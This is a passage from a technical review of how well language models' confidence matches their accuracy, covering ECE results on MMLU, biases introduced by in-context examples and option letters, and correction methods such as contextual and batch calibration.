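If the model is right 80% of the time on such questions, the measured confidence of 0.54 makes it look badly underconfident. It could also look overconfident. If the listed wording of the right answer received 0.75 of that answer's 0.80 probability, and the listed wordings of the other two answers received only 0.03 and 0.02, the rescaled confidence would be 0.94. Longer options are also at a disadvantage because a text can never be more probable than its own beginning. For example, "carbon dioxide from the air" can't receive more probability than "carbon dioxide". The size and direction of the error depend on how the options are phrased, so no single correction would fix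 every question.

Showing the model lettered options avoids this, because the probability it would have split among "CO2", "carbon dioxide" and other wordings of the same answer then goes to one letter.

Base models can also be well calibrated without lettered options. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence on open questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 responses mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. They tested base models from four families on trivia, factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. When the models answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. This suggests that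 poor calibration on unlettered options can come from how researchers measure confidence rather than from the model. But every prompt in the study contained five examples, so it can't show how the same models do without them.

Calibration was much worse in a test that used neither examples nor lettered answer options. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) had models name the intent behind 500 user requests and computed confidence from the probabilities of the text they generated. ECE was 0.17 for the base model Qwen2.5-7B, 0.22 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B. The same Llama model has an ECE of about 0.005 on MMLU with lettered options and no examples. The tasks differ too much to isolate the effect of the letters, but the results show that a model can be well calibrated on MMLU and poorly calibrated on another task with a different way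 of measuring confidence.

### Base models from 2023 to 2025

Newer base models with public weights make the zero-shot results for GPT-3 look unusual. *Mind the Gap* measured ECE on 14,042 MMLU questions with lettered options. These are its results for base models without examples, with the confidence read from the letter together with the space before it. (ECE is in percentage points.)

| Base model | Accuracy | ECE |
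|---|---|---|
| GPT Neo 2.7B | 24.4% | 4.05 |
| Llama 2 7B | 38.9% | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.0% | 1.74 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.3% | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.0% | 3.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.3% | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.6% | 1.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.2% | 0.72 |

All the models except GPT Neo, which is older and much weaker, have an ECE of about 3 points or less, and four are below one point.

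The paper also tested Llama 3.1 8B with five examples. Accuracy rose from 63.9% to 65.8%, and ECE fell from 0.50 to 0.37 points. The fall in ECE is not evidence that the examples improved calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of between half a point and one point on this many questions. Both results are at or below the bottom of that range, so the model was indistinguishable from a perfectly calibrated one both with and without the examples.

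Average confidence rose along with accuracy. ECE is never smaller than the gap between the two, so average confidence was within 0.50 points of 63.9% without examples and within 0.37 points of 65.8% with them. It therefore rose by between 1 and 2.8 points, while accuracy rose by 1.9. If average confidence had stayed the same, the model would have been underconfident with examples.

Changes in layout affected this model's calibration more than the five examples did. Without examples, putting the letters in parentheses gave an ECE of 1.07, and replacing them with numbers gave 1.94. Listing the options before the question raised ECE to 2.74 and cut accuracy to 48.0%. Shuffling the options had little effect, with ECE between 0.41 and 0.64 in five random orders.

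A later paper, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), reports higher ECEs for some of the same models. Across six base models tested on MMLU without examples, ECE ranged from 4.0 points for Qwen3 30B to 10.3 for Gemma 3 27B. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 6.6 points, thirteen times the result in *Mind the Gap*.

The two sets of figures are not comparable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report computing ECE from the probabilities of all four options, not only the top one. They also seem to have used far fewer questions. All six accuracies match a whole number of right answers out of 285 (the 62.81% for Llama 3.1 8B, for example, is 179 out of 285), which suggests a sample of that size. With 285 questions, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 2 points by their method, which does not explain all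 of the difference. The two papers also worded their prompts slightly differently. The measurement that used more questions is the better guide to calibration on MMLU as a whole.

### Why the two early studies disagree

The layout of the options can't explain the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 studies, because Hendrycks and colleagues also showed GPT-3 lettered options and read the probabilities of the letters. The choice of benchmark can't explain it either, since Kadavath and colleagues also found good calibration for their larger models on MMLU. Another possible explanation is the token they read, because GPT Neo's ECE is 12.0 points when the evaluator reads the letter without its space and 4.05 with it. But *Mind the Gap* lists the MMLU paper among those that read the letter with its space, which usually gives better calibration.

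Hendrycks and colleagues used the same five examples for every question in a subject. Kadavath and colleagues drew theirs at random from the test, within the same task for BIG-bench and across all subjects for MMLU. If a particular set of examples biases a model towards some answers, a fixed set biases it the same way on every question in the subject, which adds to that subject's gap. With random sets, these biases partly cancel out. Using fixed examples could have made GPT-3's five-shot results look worse, but it doesn't affect the zero-shot results, where the disagreement is greatest.

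A model with chance accuracy on four-option questions is calibrated only if it gives each option a probability of about 25%. If a bias towards one letter raises its top probability to 45%, it is 20 points overconfident. GPT-3 was near chance in several subjects, so it was at risk of this error. But low accuracy alone does not cause the error. Llama 2 7B has an accuracy of 38.9%, close to GPT-3's 37.7% without examples, and its ECE is 1.15 points. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration were unrelated across BIG-bench tasks.

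Hendrycks and colleagues looked at each subject separately, while Kadavath and colleagues pooled questions from many tasks. Suppose a model has 50% confidence in every answer and is right on 30% of the mathematics questions and 70% of the history questions. If the two subjects have equally many questions, the pooled results show perfect calibration, although the model is off by 20 percentage points in each subject. Narrower bins would not reveal the errors, because all the answers have the same confidence.

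Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, looked for this effect in LLaMA-65B, an earlier base model from Meta. The "few-shot" in their title refers to a correction method. The model's ECE was lower on MMLU as a whole than on most of the 57 individual subjects. In a group of five subjects, the pooled ECE was 0.02, while the ECE for virology was 250% higher, or about 0.07.

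Small samples cause part of this difference. On 100 questions in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model can have an expected ECE of about 0.11, so 0.07 in a single subject is weak evidence of a real error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples make their MMLU curves jagged, but they report the same pattern with larger samples on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Pooling therefore seems to hide real errors, though they are probably smaller than those measured on MMLU.

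The 24-point gap for GPT-3 does not have this weakness, because it is a simple difference of averages and too large to be due to chance. Anthropic's models may have had similar gaps in some subjects that are not visible in the pooled results. The newer models in *Mind the Gap* may have had them too, since a pooled ECE of 0.50 points is compatible with larger errors in opposite directions in law and mathematics.

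If larger models are better calibrated, GPT-3 should have been better calibrated than Anthropic's models, since it had more than three times as many parameters as the largest of them. The amount of training text is a more plausible explanation. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, while Anthropic trained its models on 850 billion, about 16 per parameter for the largest. The content of the text also differed, and a model that has seen more exam questions followed by answers has had more opportunity to learn how often its guesses are right.

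Differences in training and in pooling are the most plausible explanations, but these studies can't separate them. Separating them would require a pooled ECE for GPT-3, or the gap in each subject for Anthropic's models, with the same questions and examples in both cases.

### Why next-token training favours calibration

A base model's calibration likely comes from the loss, the quantity that training reduces, even though its developers never train it to report its confidence. For each token of the training text, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

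Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Their argument applies directly to lettered answers. On average, the part of the loss that depends on this confidence is

−0.6 × ln(0.7) − 0.4 × ln(0.3) = 0.696

Now lower the top probability from 0.7 to 0.6 whenever this situation arises, and raise the other options in proportion so that they total 0.4. The loss becomes

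−0.6 × ln(0.6) − 0.4 × ln(0.4) = 0.673

The model has learned nothing new about any question, and its answers are the same, but its loss is lower by 0.023. In general, for a confidence c and an accuracy A, the possible saving is

A × ln(A/c) + (1 − A) × ln((1 − A)/(1 − c))

This is zero if c equals A and positive otherwise. With any miscalibration of this kind, a simple adjustment of the probabilities would lower the loss, so training pushes the model toward that adjustment. The push is much weaker for small errors, because the possible reduction in loss shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between c and A. At 61% confidence and 60% accuracy, the reduction is only 0.0002, about a hundredth of what it is at 70% confidence.

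Nakkiran and colleagues turn this into a three-step argument, but fully prove only the first step. They prove that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment based only on that confidence would lower its loss on those questions. They then assume that training finds any adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. This is weaker than assuming that training finds the best possible model, and they cite a partial theoretical justification from earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues. Finally, they argue that the adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it begins to answer, how likely it is to give each answer. This condition is almost automatic for a lettered answer, since the model's confidence is the probability of the next token, but it is much harder to meet when the answer follows a long calculation.

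The argument applies only to models trained with this kind of loss, so it gives no reason to expect that models will stay calibrated after preference training. It is also weaker for exams, because training lowers the loss over all of the training text, while a benchmark measures calibration on one small kind of text. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their argument requires the model to have no easy improvements left on each test separately, which they consider plausible if similar text makes up a reasonable share of the training data. Questions that end in "Answer:" and a single letter are rare on the web, and questions on any one subject are rarer still. A model could therefore be 20 points overconfident in one MMLU subject with almost no increase in its total loss. This is consistent with GPT-3's errors and with calibration tending to be worse on single subjects than on the whole benchmark.

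This gap also suggests what five examples might contribute. A base model is trained to predict the letter that comes next in a document, whether or not that letter is the right answer. After a question with no examples, the next letter could come from an answer key, a student's guess or a joke. Five correctly answered questions make an answer key more likely, so predicting the next letter becomes more like predicting the right answer. If this explanation is correct, examples should help most when the question alone doesn't make clear what kind of document the model is continuing. They should help little when the model has seen so many exams in training that the layout alone makes this clear, as may be the case for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

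If base models predict what people write, their calibration should be worse where people often write false things. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, offers some support. *Mind the Gap* reports that Llama 3.1 8B, without examples, has an ECE of 7.1 points on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.50 on MMLU. Chance would account for only about 3 of the 7.1 points, even though TruthfulQA has just 817 questions. The effect may fade in stronger models. Llama 3.1 70B has an ECE of 2.1 points on the same test, and Kadavath and colleagues also found their larger models well calibrated on it.

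## How examples bias a model towards certain answers

Solved examples may help a base model by showing that the text it is continuing is an answer key. But they also put particular answers into the prompt in a particular order, and neither those answers nor their order should affect the answer to the next question. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that both strongly affected GPT-3's predictions, and that GPT-3 favoured some answers even when the prompt had no examples.

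### Three biases in GPT-3

Much of the evidence comes from SST-2, a set of film reviews that the model must label "Positive" or "Negative". The test set is balanced, so an accurate model should give each label about half the time.

Majority label bias is a tendency to give the answer that is most frequent among the examples. If there is only one example, the model tends to repeat that example's answer. On DBPedia, a task with 14 topics, the accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues attribute such falls to this repetition. The bias also affects questions without a fixed list of answers. On LAMA, where the model completes factual sentences such as "Obama was born in", 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, compared with 24.7% of the correct answers.

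Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh majority label bias. When three positive reviews came first and one negative review came last, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative.

Common token bias is a model's tendency to give answers that are common in its training text. On DBPedia, GPT-3 chose the topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test has the same number of texts on each. Across the 14 topics, how often GPT-3 chose a topic had a correlation of 0.67 with how common the topic's name is.

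Zhao and colleagues measured this last correlation without examples. Of the three biases, only common token bias can occur in a zero-shot prompt, because majority label bias and recency bias come from the examples. In a few-shot prompt, all three can add up or partly cancel.

Recent models favor well-known options, a preference that resembles common token bias. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions in which every wrong option was better known than the right one. The models chose a wrong option 66% of the time, and their confidence stayed high.

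### How much the choice and order of examples matter

Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four SST-2 examples and tested the 2.7-billion-parameter model with each set in every possible order. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. In another test with two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when it came last, close to the roughly 50% that a model would score by giving every review the same label.

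Neither more examples nor a larger model reliably solved the problem. Accuracy still varied widely with 16 examples in the prompt. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, was fairly stable on SST-2 but not on CB, a task about whether one statement follows from another. With four examples, its accuracy on CB averaged 45.2%, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points across sets of examples.

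A biased model may still be good at ranking reviews from negative to positive. With one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a probability above 50% of being positive, so it labelled them wrongly. Raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 68% would have made 94% of its labels correct.

Such a shift also distorts confidence. Suppose a model would be perfectly calibrated, except that a bias multiplies the odds of "Positive" by four. (The odds are the probability of "Positive" divided by the probability of "Negative".)

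| True chance that the review is positive | Model's probability of "Positive" | Answer | Confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | Positive | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | Positive | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | Positive | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | Negative | 0.69 | 0.90 |

The model is overconfident when it answers "Positive" and underconfident when it answers "Negative". ECE can hide much of this. The last two rows fall into the same bin, from 0.6 to 0.7. If they contain the same number of reviews, the bin has an average confidence of 0.66 and an accuracy of 0.60. The difference is only 0.06, although the confidence is 0.33 too high in one row and 0.21 too low in the other.

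### Preferences for option letters

Many models are biased towards certain answer letters in multiple-choice tests. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested Llama 30B on 1,000 MMLU questions in which each letter was the correct answer 250 times. The model chose A for 34.6% of them, B for 27.3%, C for 22.3% and D for 15.8%.

Shuffling the options at random doesn't reveal such a preference in the overall accuracy, because the right answers stay spread over the four letters and gains on A offset losses on D. The small effect of shuffling that *Mind the Gap* found for Llama 3.1 8B is therefore compatible with a letter preference. Zheng and colleagues instead rearranged the options so that the right answer always had the same letter. These are some of their results on MMLU without examples:

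| Accuracy (%) | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama 30B gains 27 points when the right answer moves from D to A, while Falcon 40B Instruct loses 31.

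A model might be biased towards the letter A itself or towards whichever option comes first. To distinguish these biases, Zheng and colleagues reordered the letters in one test, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and removed them in another. They measured bias by how much accuracy differed between questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the standard deviation of these four accuracies was 5.5 points with normal letters, 5.1 with reordered letters and 1.0 with none, so the bias was mainly towards the letters. This held for most of the 20 models they tested, but for Llama 2 13B and 70B the standard deviation on MMLU was slightly higher without letters. Removing the letters is also a poor remedy because it usually lowers accuracy.

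Five examples often reduced the preference but could also change its direction. Llama 30B avoided C without examples and favoured it with five.

A preference for one answer matters most when the model has little other evidence. If a preference for A multiplies its odds by four, a probability of 50% becomes 80%, but 99% becomes only 99.7%. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a pattern consistent with this in models that answer questions about images. On easy tasks, the models chose each letter about as often as it was right, but on hard ones, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose A nearly three times as often as it was right.

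### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no labelled data beyond the examples already in the prompt. They called it contextual calibration:

1. Keep the prompt and its examples, but replace the test input with text that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability the model gives to each answer. An unbiased model would give them all the same probability.
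3. For each real test input, divide the probability of each answer by the one recorded for it.
4. Rescale the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose that when the input is "N/A", the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.8 and "Negative" 0.2. When the input is a real review, it gives "Positive" 0.7 and "Negative" 0.3.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Test review | 0.7 | 0.3 |
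| Test review divided by empty input | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| After rescaling | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The answer changes from "Positive" to "Negative". The model gave "Positive" a probability of 0.7 with the review and a higher probability without it, so the review counted as evidence for "Negative".

Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from "N/A", an empty string and a marker that some models use for a hidden word. With four SST-2 examples, the correction raised the average accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter model from 59.1% to 79.9%. It also helped without examples, where any bias must come from the model itself or the prompt's wording. On DBPedia, it raised the zero-shot accuracy of the largest model from 22.0% to 59.7%. The gain was small where the model was already accurate. With four SST-2 examples, the largest model went from 93.6% to 94.3%.

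How much the correction helps depends on the choice of empty input. On AGNews, a task of sorting news articles by topic, zero-shot accuracy was 48.5% without the correction, 57.3% with "abc" as the empty input and 66.5% with the combination of three.

An input meant to be empty, such as "N/A", can also favour one answer. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When both the question and the sentence are "N/A", they match, which biases the model towards "yes". The method then corrects for a bias that the model doesn't have on real questions. With one example per answer, it lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S on this task from 81.2% to 56.9%.

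### Other ways to estimate the bias

Zheng and colleagues estimate a model's preference for certain option letters from its answers to real questions. Suppose a model has to say whether Mercury or Venus is closer to the Sun. It gives Mercury a probability of 0.9 when Mercury is option A, but only 0.6 when Mercury is option B. Across the two orders, A therefore receives 0.9 and 0.4, and B receives 0.1 and 0.6. Multiplying the two values for each letter, taking the square root and rescaling gives 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B. Because each planet had each letter once, these values estimate the preference for the letters themselves. Dividing the original probabilities by them and rescaling, as in contextual calibration, gives Mercury 0.79 in both orders.

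Their method, PriDe, does this for a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and applies the average preference to the rest. It assumes that the preference is about the same for every question. An alternative that takes more computation is to give every option each letter once and average the probabilities, which would give Mercury 0.75. Zheng and colleagues found that this averaging makes the probabilities much flatter.

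Batch calibration, the method of Zhou and colleagues, averages the probability of each answer over many real test inputs, without using their labels, and treats this average as the bias to remove. On 13 tasks with one example per answer, PaLM 2-S averaged 66.2% accuracy without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration. About ten inputs were enough for good results.

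Batch calibration works if the answers are roughly balanced. Suppose 90% of the reviews in a batch are positive, and the model correctly gives "Positive" an average probability of 0.9. Batch calibration would treat this as bias and lower a review's probability of being positive from 0.8 to 0.31. Zhou and colleagues also describe a version that uses labelled data to choose how strongly to apply the correction, which should reduce this risk.

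Both methods estimate one bias for many questions, but some systems choose different examples for each question, which may change the bias. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, assume that each example shifts the model towards its answer, and that the shift is larger when the model expected that answer less. They measure how unexpected the answer was by its surprise, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the answer before reading it. The surprise is 0.11 for an answer with a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for one with a probability of 0.1. A small network, trained on labelled data, turns the sequence of surprises into a correction for each possible answer.

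With three examples, Surprise Calibration raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B over eight tasks from 74.1% to 78.7%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 72.8%. Tan and colleagues also noticed that their models shifted away from the most recent answer when given few examples, and that this effect faded as they added more. Zhao and colleagues had seen GPT-3 shift towards the most recent answer. A correction that assumes a fixed recency bias could therefore make models like Tan's worse.

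He, Long and Roy (2024), in *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, adjusted about 0.1% of the parameters of RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words, so that empty inputs gave more even probabilities across the possible answers. On a set of tweets, accuracy rose from 19.7% to 51.7% without examples and from 21.0% to 49.4% with them. Examples alone had hardly helped, so most of the problem probably lay in the model rather than the prompt. The adjustment has to stop early, because a model adjusted too far may give every answer the same probability regardless of the input.

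### Two meanings of "calibration"

Zhao and colleagues compare their method, contextual calibration, to setting a weighing scale to zero before use. It aims to remove bias from the model's answers and make them more accurate. They distinguish this in a footnote from statistical calibration, which means matching confidence to accuracy. After contextual calibration, answers given with 70% confidence may still be right far more or less often than that.

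Suppose a model gives 0.95 to whichever answer it chooses but is right only 70% of the time, and gives 0.5 to each answer for an empty input. Contextual calibration divides both probabilities by the same number and changes nothing, so the model stays 25 points overconfident.

When there is a bias, correcting for it can improve or worsen calibration. The invented model with the fourfold bias would give an empty input such as "N/A" probabilities of 0.8 for "Positive" and 0.2 for "Negative", and dividing by these values would make it perfectly calibrated. But suppose another model gives "N/A" the same probabilities and has no such bias on real reviews. When it gives "Positive" a probability of 0.7, the review is positive 70% of the time. After the correction, it answers "Negative" for such a review with a confidence of 0.63, and is right only 30% of the time.

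In the last step of their method, Zhao and colleagues only needed to know which result of the division was largest, so their choice of answer depended little on confidence. Dividing 0.875 and 1.5 by their sum gives "Negative" a confidence of 0.63, while the softmax in their general formula would give 0.65. Both calculations lead to the same answer, so we can't use accuracy to tell which confidence is better. Zhou and colleagues also judged their corrections mainly by accuracy, as did Tan and colleagues.

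In a paper published in October 2026, Dhar and colleagues tested how one such correction, In-Context Calibration (ICC), affects ECE. ICC, which Jang and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the model predict the answer to each example with that example left out of the prompt, and uses these predictions to estimate the bias. With randomly chosen examples, ICC raised the average ECE of Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model, from 25.7% to 27.8% over eight tasks. ECE rose on six of the tasks, but by only 0.1 points on one of them.

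Dhar and colleagues suggest that subtracting an estimated bias can do harm when the examples are not representative. The largest increase, from 21.2% to 28.9%, fits this explanation because it came on a task where a user's request can have dozens of intents, more than a short list of examples can cover. However, the evidence is limited. Dhar and colleagues tested ICC on only one model, because it needed a lot of computation and had shown no gains in small trials, and they were comparing it with their own method.

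The same experiment included a simpler remedy for order effects, which averages the model's probabilities over five orders of the examples. This lowered ECE on all eight tasks, from 25.7% to 21.4% on average. Some of the improvement may have come from removing order effects, but averaging predictions that disagree also lowers confidence, which would reduce the ECE of any model this overconfident.

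## How confidence changes as examples are added

Examples in a prompt usually raise accuracy, but they also bring biases of their own, and the balance between the two may depend on how many examples there are. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three of Meta's LLaMA base models, which have 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. They drew 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 8 examples at random from each task's training data, repeated every experiment ten times and computed ECE with ten bins. These are their results for LLaMA-30B on four classification tasks:

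| Task | Measure | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | ECE | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.067 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| | Accuracy | 0.370 | 0.830 | 0.817 | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.855 |
| SST-2 | ECE | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.139 | 0.126 | 0.112 | 0.080 |
| | Accuracy | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| CB | ECE | 0.069 | 0.312 | 0.216 | 0.217 | 0.192 | 0.181 |
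| | Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.696 | 0.789 | 0.834 | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| RTE | ECE | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| | Accuracy | 0.672 | 0.742 | 0.747 | 0.738 | 0.748 | 0.752 |

AGNews is the news topic task, and SST-2 is the film review task. In RTE, as in CB, the model judges whether a statement follows from a passage, but RTE has two possible answers instead of three.

The effect of adding examples differs across the four tasks. On AGNews, one example cuts ECE from 0.261 to 0.043, and further examples change little. On SST-2, ECE doubles with the first example and returns to its starting level with eight. On CB, it more than quadruples and is still 0.181 with eight examples, while on RTE it never exceeds 0.06. Zhang and colleagues summarise their results by saying that miscalibration rises and then falls, which describes SST-2 well but not AGNews.

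ECE can also change differently for different models on the same task. On AGNews, the ECE of LLaMA-7B rose from 0.067 without examples to 0.225 with two, then fell to 0.075 with eight. Across the three models and four tasks, the first example raised ECE in 10 of 12 cases. With eight examples, ECE was lower than with one in 10 cases, but higher than with none in 8. On AGNews, SST-2 and CB, the ECE of Mistral 7B, a base model from another company, changed in much the same way as that of LLaMA-30B, so part of the pattern seems to come from the task.

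The results for CB are the least certain. The three LLaMA models have zero-shot accuracies of 0.482, 0.554 and 0.500 on CB, which match 27, 31 and 28 right answers out of 56, so the test set probably has only 56 questions. With so few questions, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences fill seven bins would have a measured ECE of about 0.11, and averaging over ten repetitions doesn't remove this error. If its confidences filled only one or two bins, as they might without examples, the measured ECE would be 0.05 to 0.08. Chance can therefore explain the zero-shot ECE of 0.069 and part of the later values, but not the peak of 0.312.

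The paper also contains a second set of ECEs for LLaMA-30B, which differs from the first even though the accuracies are the same. On SST-2, the second set has 0.339 with one example and 0.287 with eight, instead of 0.163 and 0.080. The two sets agree at two and three examples, so the values in the second set drop from 0.339 to 0.139 and later rise to 0.310. These jumps look more like a mixture of two calculations than the behaviour of a model. ECE rises with the first example in both sets. It recovers by eight examples only in the first set, but this recovery is probably real because the two smaller LLaMA models also recover on SST-2.

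### Too little confidence on SST-2

A high ECE can mean too much confidence or too little. Accuracy limits how much of it can be overconfidence. In an overconfident bin with accuracy Aₖ, the difference Cₖ − Aₖ is at most 1 − Aₖ, because confidence can't exceed 1. That limit is the share of wrong answers in the bin. Adding up the bins gives

overconfident part of ECE ≤ share of wrong answers overall = 1 − A

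With one example, LLaMA-30B classifies 93% of the SST-2 reviews correctly, so overconfidence can contribute at most 0.07 to its ECE of 0.163. Underconfidence must contribute at least 0.093, and probably more, because overconfidence would reach 0.07 only if every wrong answer fell into a bin where the model was completely certain. If all of the calibration error is underconfidence, the model's average confidence is 0.93 − 0.163 ≈ 0.77.

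The same calculation for eight examples gives at most 0.036 of overconfidence and at least 0.044 of underconfidence. If all of the error is again underconfidence, average confidence is 0.88. Accuracy would then have risen by 3 points and confidence by 12 between one example and eight, so ECE would have fallen mostly because confidence rose closer to accuracy.

LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B had a low ECE on SST-2 without examples because they were guessing with a confidence close to 50%. Both had a zero-shot accuracy of 0.483, which is no better than chance. Their ECEs were 0.038 and 0.051, so their average confidence can't be above 0.54. One example raised their accuracy to 0.799 and 0.918, and their ECE to 0.142 and 0.134. Most users would accept the higher ECE in return for the higher accuracy, but an operator with a fixed confidence cutoff would send many correct answers to a human reviewer.

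### Why confidence and accuracy change at different rates

Examples can have at least four effects at once. They show the model which answers the prompt allows, make its probabilities more uneven, help it choose the right answer, and bias it towards the answers they contain. ECE depends on how fast each effect grows as examples are added.

The first effect appears in the entropy of the next token, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. Zhang and colleagues report an entropy of 3.86 for LLaMA-30B on CB without examples. If they used natural logarithms, this equals an even spread over e^3.86, or about 47, tokens. CB has only three answers, so other tokens must have held much of the probability. The entropy fell to 1.27 with one example, equal to an even spread over 3.6 tokens, and to 0.82 with eight, or 2.3 tokens. The first example moved most of the probability onto the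 permitted answers, and later ones concentrated it further among those answers.

Most other changes also came with the first example. This table compares average confidence with accuracy for LLaMA-30B:

| Task | Measure | 0 examples | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | Average confidence | 0.214 | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.865 |
| | Accuracy | 0.370 | 0.830 | 0.821 | 0.855 |
| CB | Average confidence | 0.193 | 0.566 | 0.629 | 0.577 |
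| | Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.696 | 0.814 | 0.796 |

These confidences do not seem to be rescaled over the permitted answers, because the top answer of three would then have a confidence of at least 0.33. They are not the confidences used to compute the ECEs in the first table, because a confidence of 0.193 and an accuracy of 0.500 would give a zero-shot ECE on CB of at least 0.307, not the 0.069 in the table. Rescaling should matter less once the examples have moved most of the probability onto the permitted answers.

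On AGNews, confidence and accuracy rose together and were within a point of each other after one example. On CB, confidence stayed well below accuracy at every number of examples. Some of that gap may be probability that the model assigned to tokens other than the answer labels.

Accuracy can rise faster than confidence because it depends only on which answer is most probable, while confidence depends on how probable that answer is. Suppose a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.48 for every positive review, and an example raises this to 0.55. The model's answers for these reviews all change from wrong to right, but its confidence rises only from 0.52 (in "Negative") to 0.55 (in "Positive"). Something similar may have happened on SST-2, where one example raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy by 32 points.

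Biases from the examples, such as majority label bias, should weaken as examples are added. A prompt with one film review shows only one of the two labels. If both labels are equally common, all the examples have the same label in 50% of prompts with two examples, 12.5% with four and less than 1% with eight. Consistent with this, the standard deviation of LLaMA 2 7B's accuracy on SST-2 across the ten repetitions fell from 14.0 points with one example to 4.5 with eight.

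A lack of variety in the labels can't fully explain poor calibration, though. AGNews has four topics, so a prompt with one example always leaves out three of them, but LLaMA-30B was well calibrated there. On CB, each question ends with "true, false, or neither?", so the prompt always lists the possible answers, but the model's ECE was still high.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors with few examples partly to uncertainty about the task when there is so little data. But an uncertain model can still be well calibrated if its confidence is as low as its accuracy. They also suggest that CB fails to improve with eight examples because transformers, the type of network behind these models, have difficulty relating distant parts of a long text. This is plausible because CB's passages are long, but the researchers did not test it.

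### Repeating a single example

To find out what examples contribute besides length, Zhang and colleagues filled some prompts with copies of a single film review. In one version they repeated the review together with its label. In the other they repeated only the review and gave the label once, at the end. LLaMA-7B had these results on SST-2:

| Prompt | Measure | 1 example | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
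| Different reviews, each with its label | ECE | 0.098 | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| | Accuracy | 0.740 | 0.877 | 0.917 | 0.954 |
| One review and its label, repeated | ECE | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.117 | 0.111 |
| | Accuracy | 0.740 | 0.693 | 0.801 | 0.820 |
| One review repeated, label given once | ECE | 0.098 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.219 |
| | Accuracy | 0.740 | 0.668 | 0.657 | 0.607 |

Lengthening the prompt by repeating the review, but not its label, did not help. Each added copy lowered accuracy, and ECE stayed at about 0.22. This layout also broke the pattern of one label after each review, so the model had a worse guide to what should follow the test review.

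Repeating the label as well lowered accuracy from 0.740 with one copy to 0.693 with two, but raised it to 0.820 with eight. This effect was more surprising because eight copies contain no more information about film reviews than one does, and showing the same label eight times should strengthen majority label bias. The repeated layout probably made it clearer that a label should follow each review. ECE rose and then partly fell, so it can follow this pattern without new information about the task.

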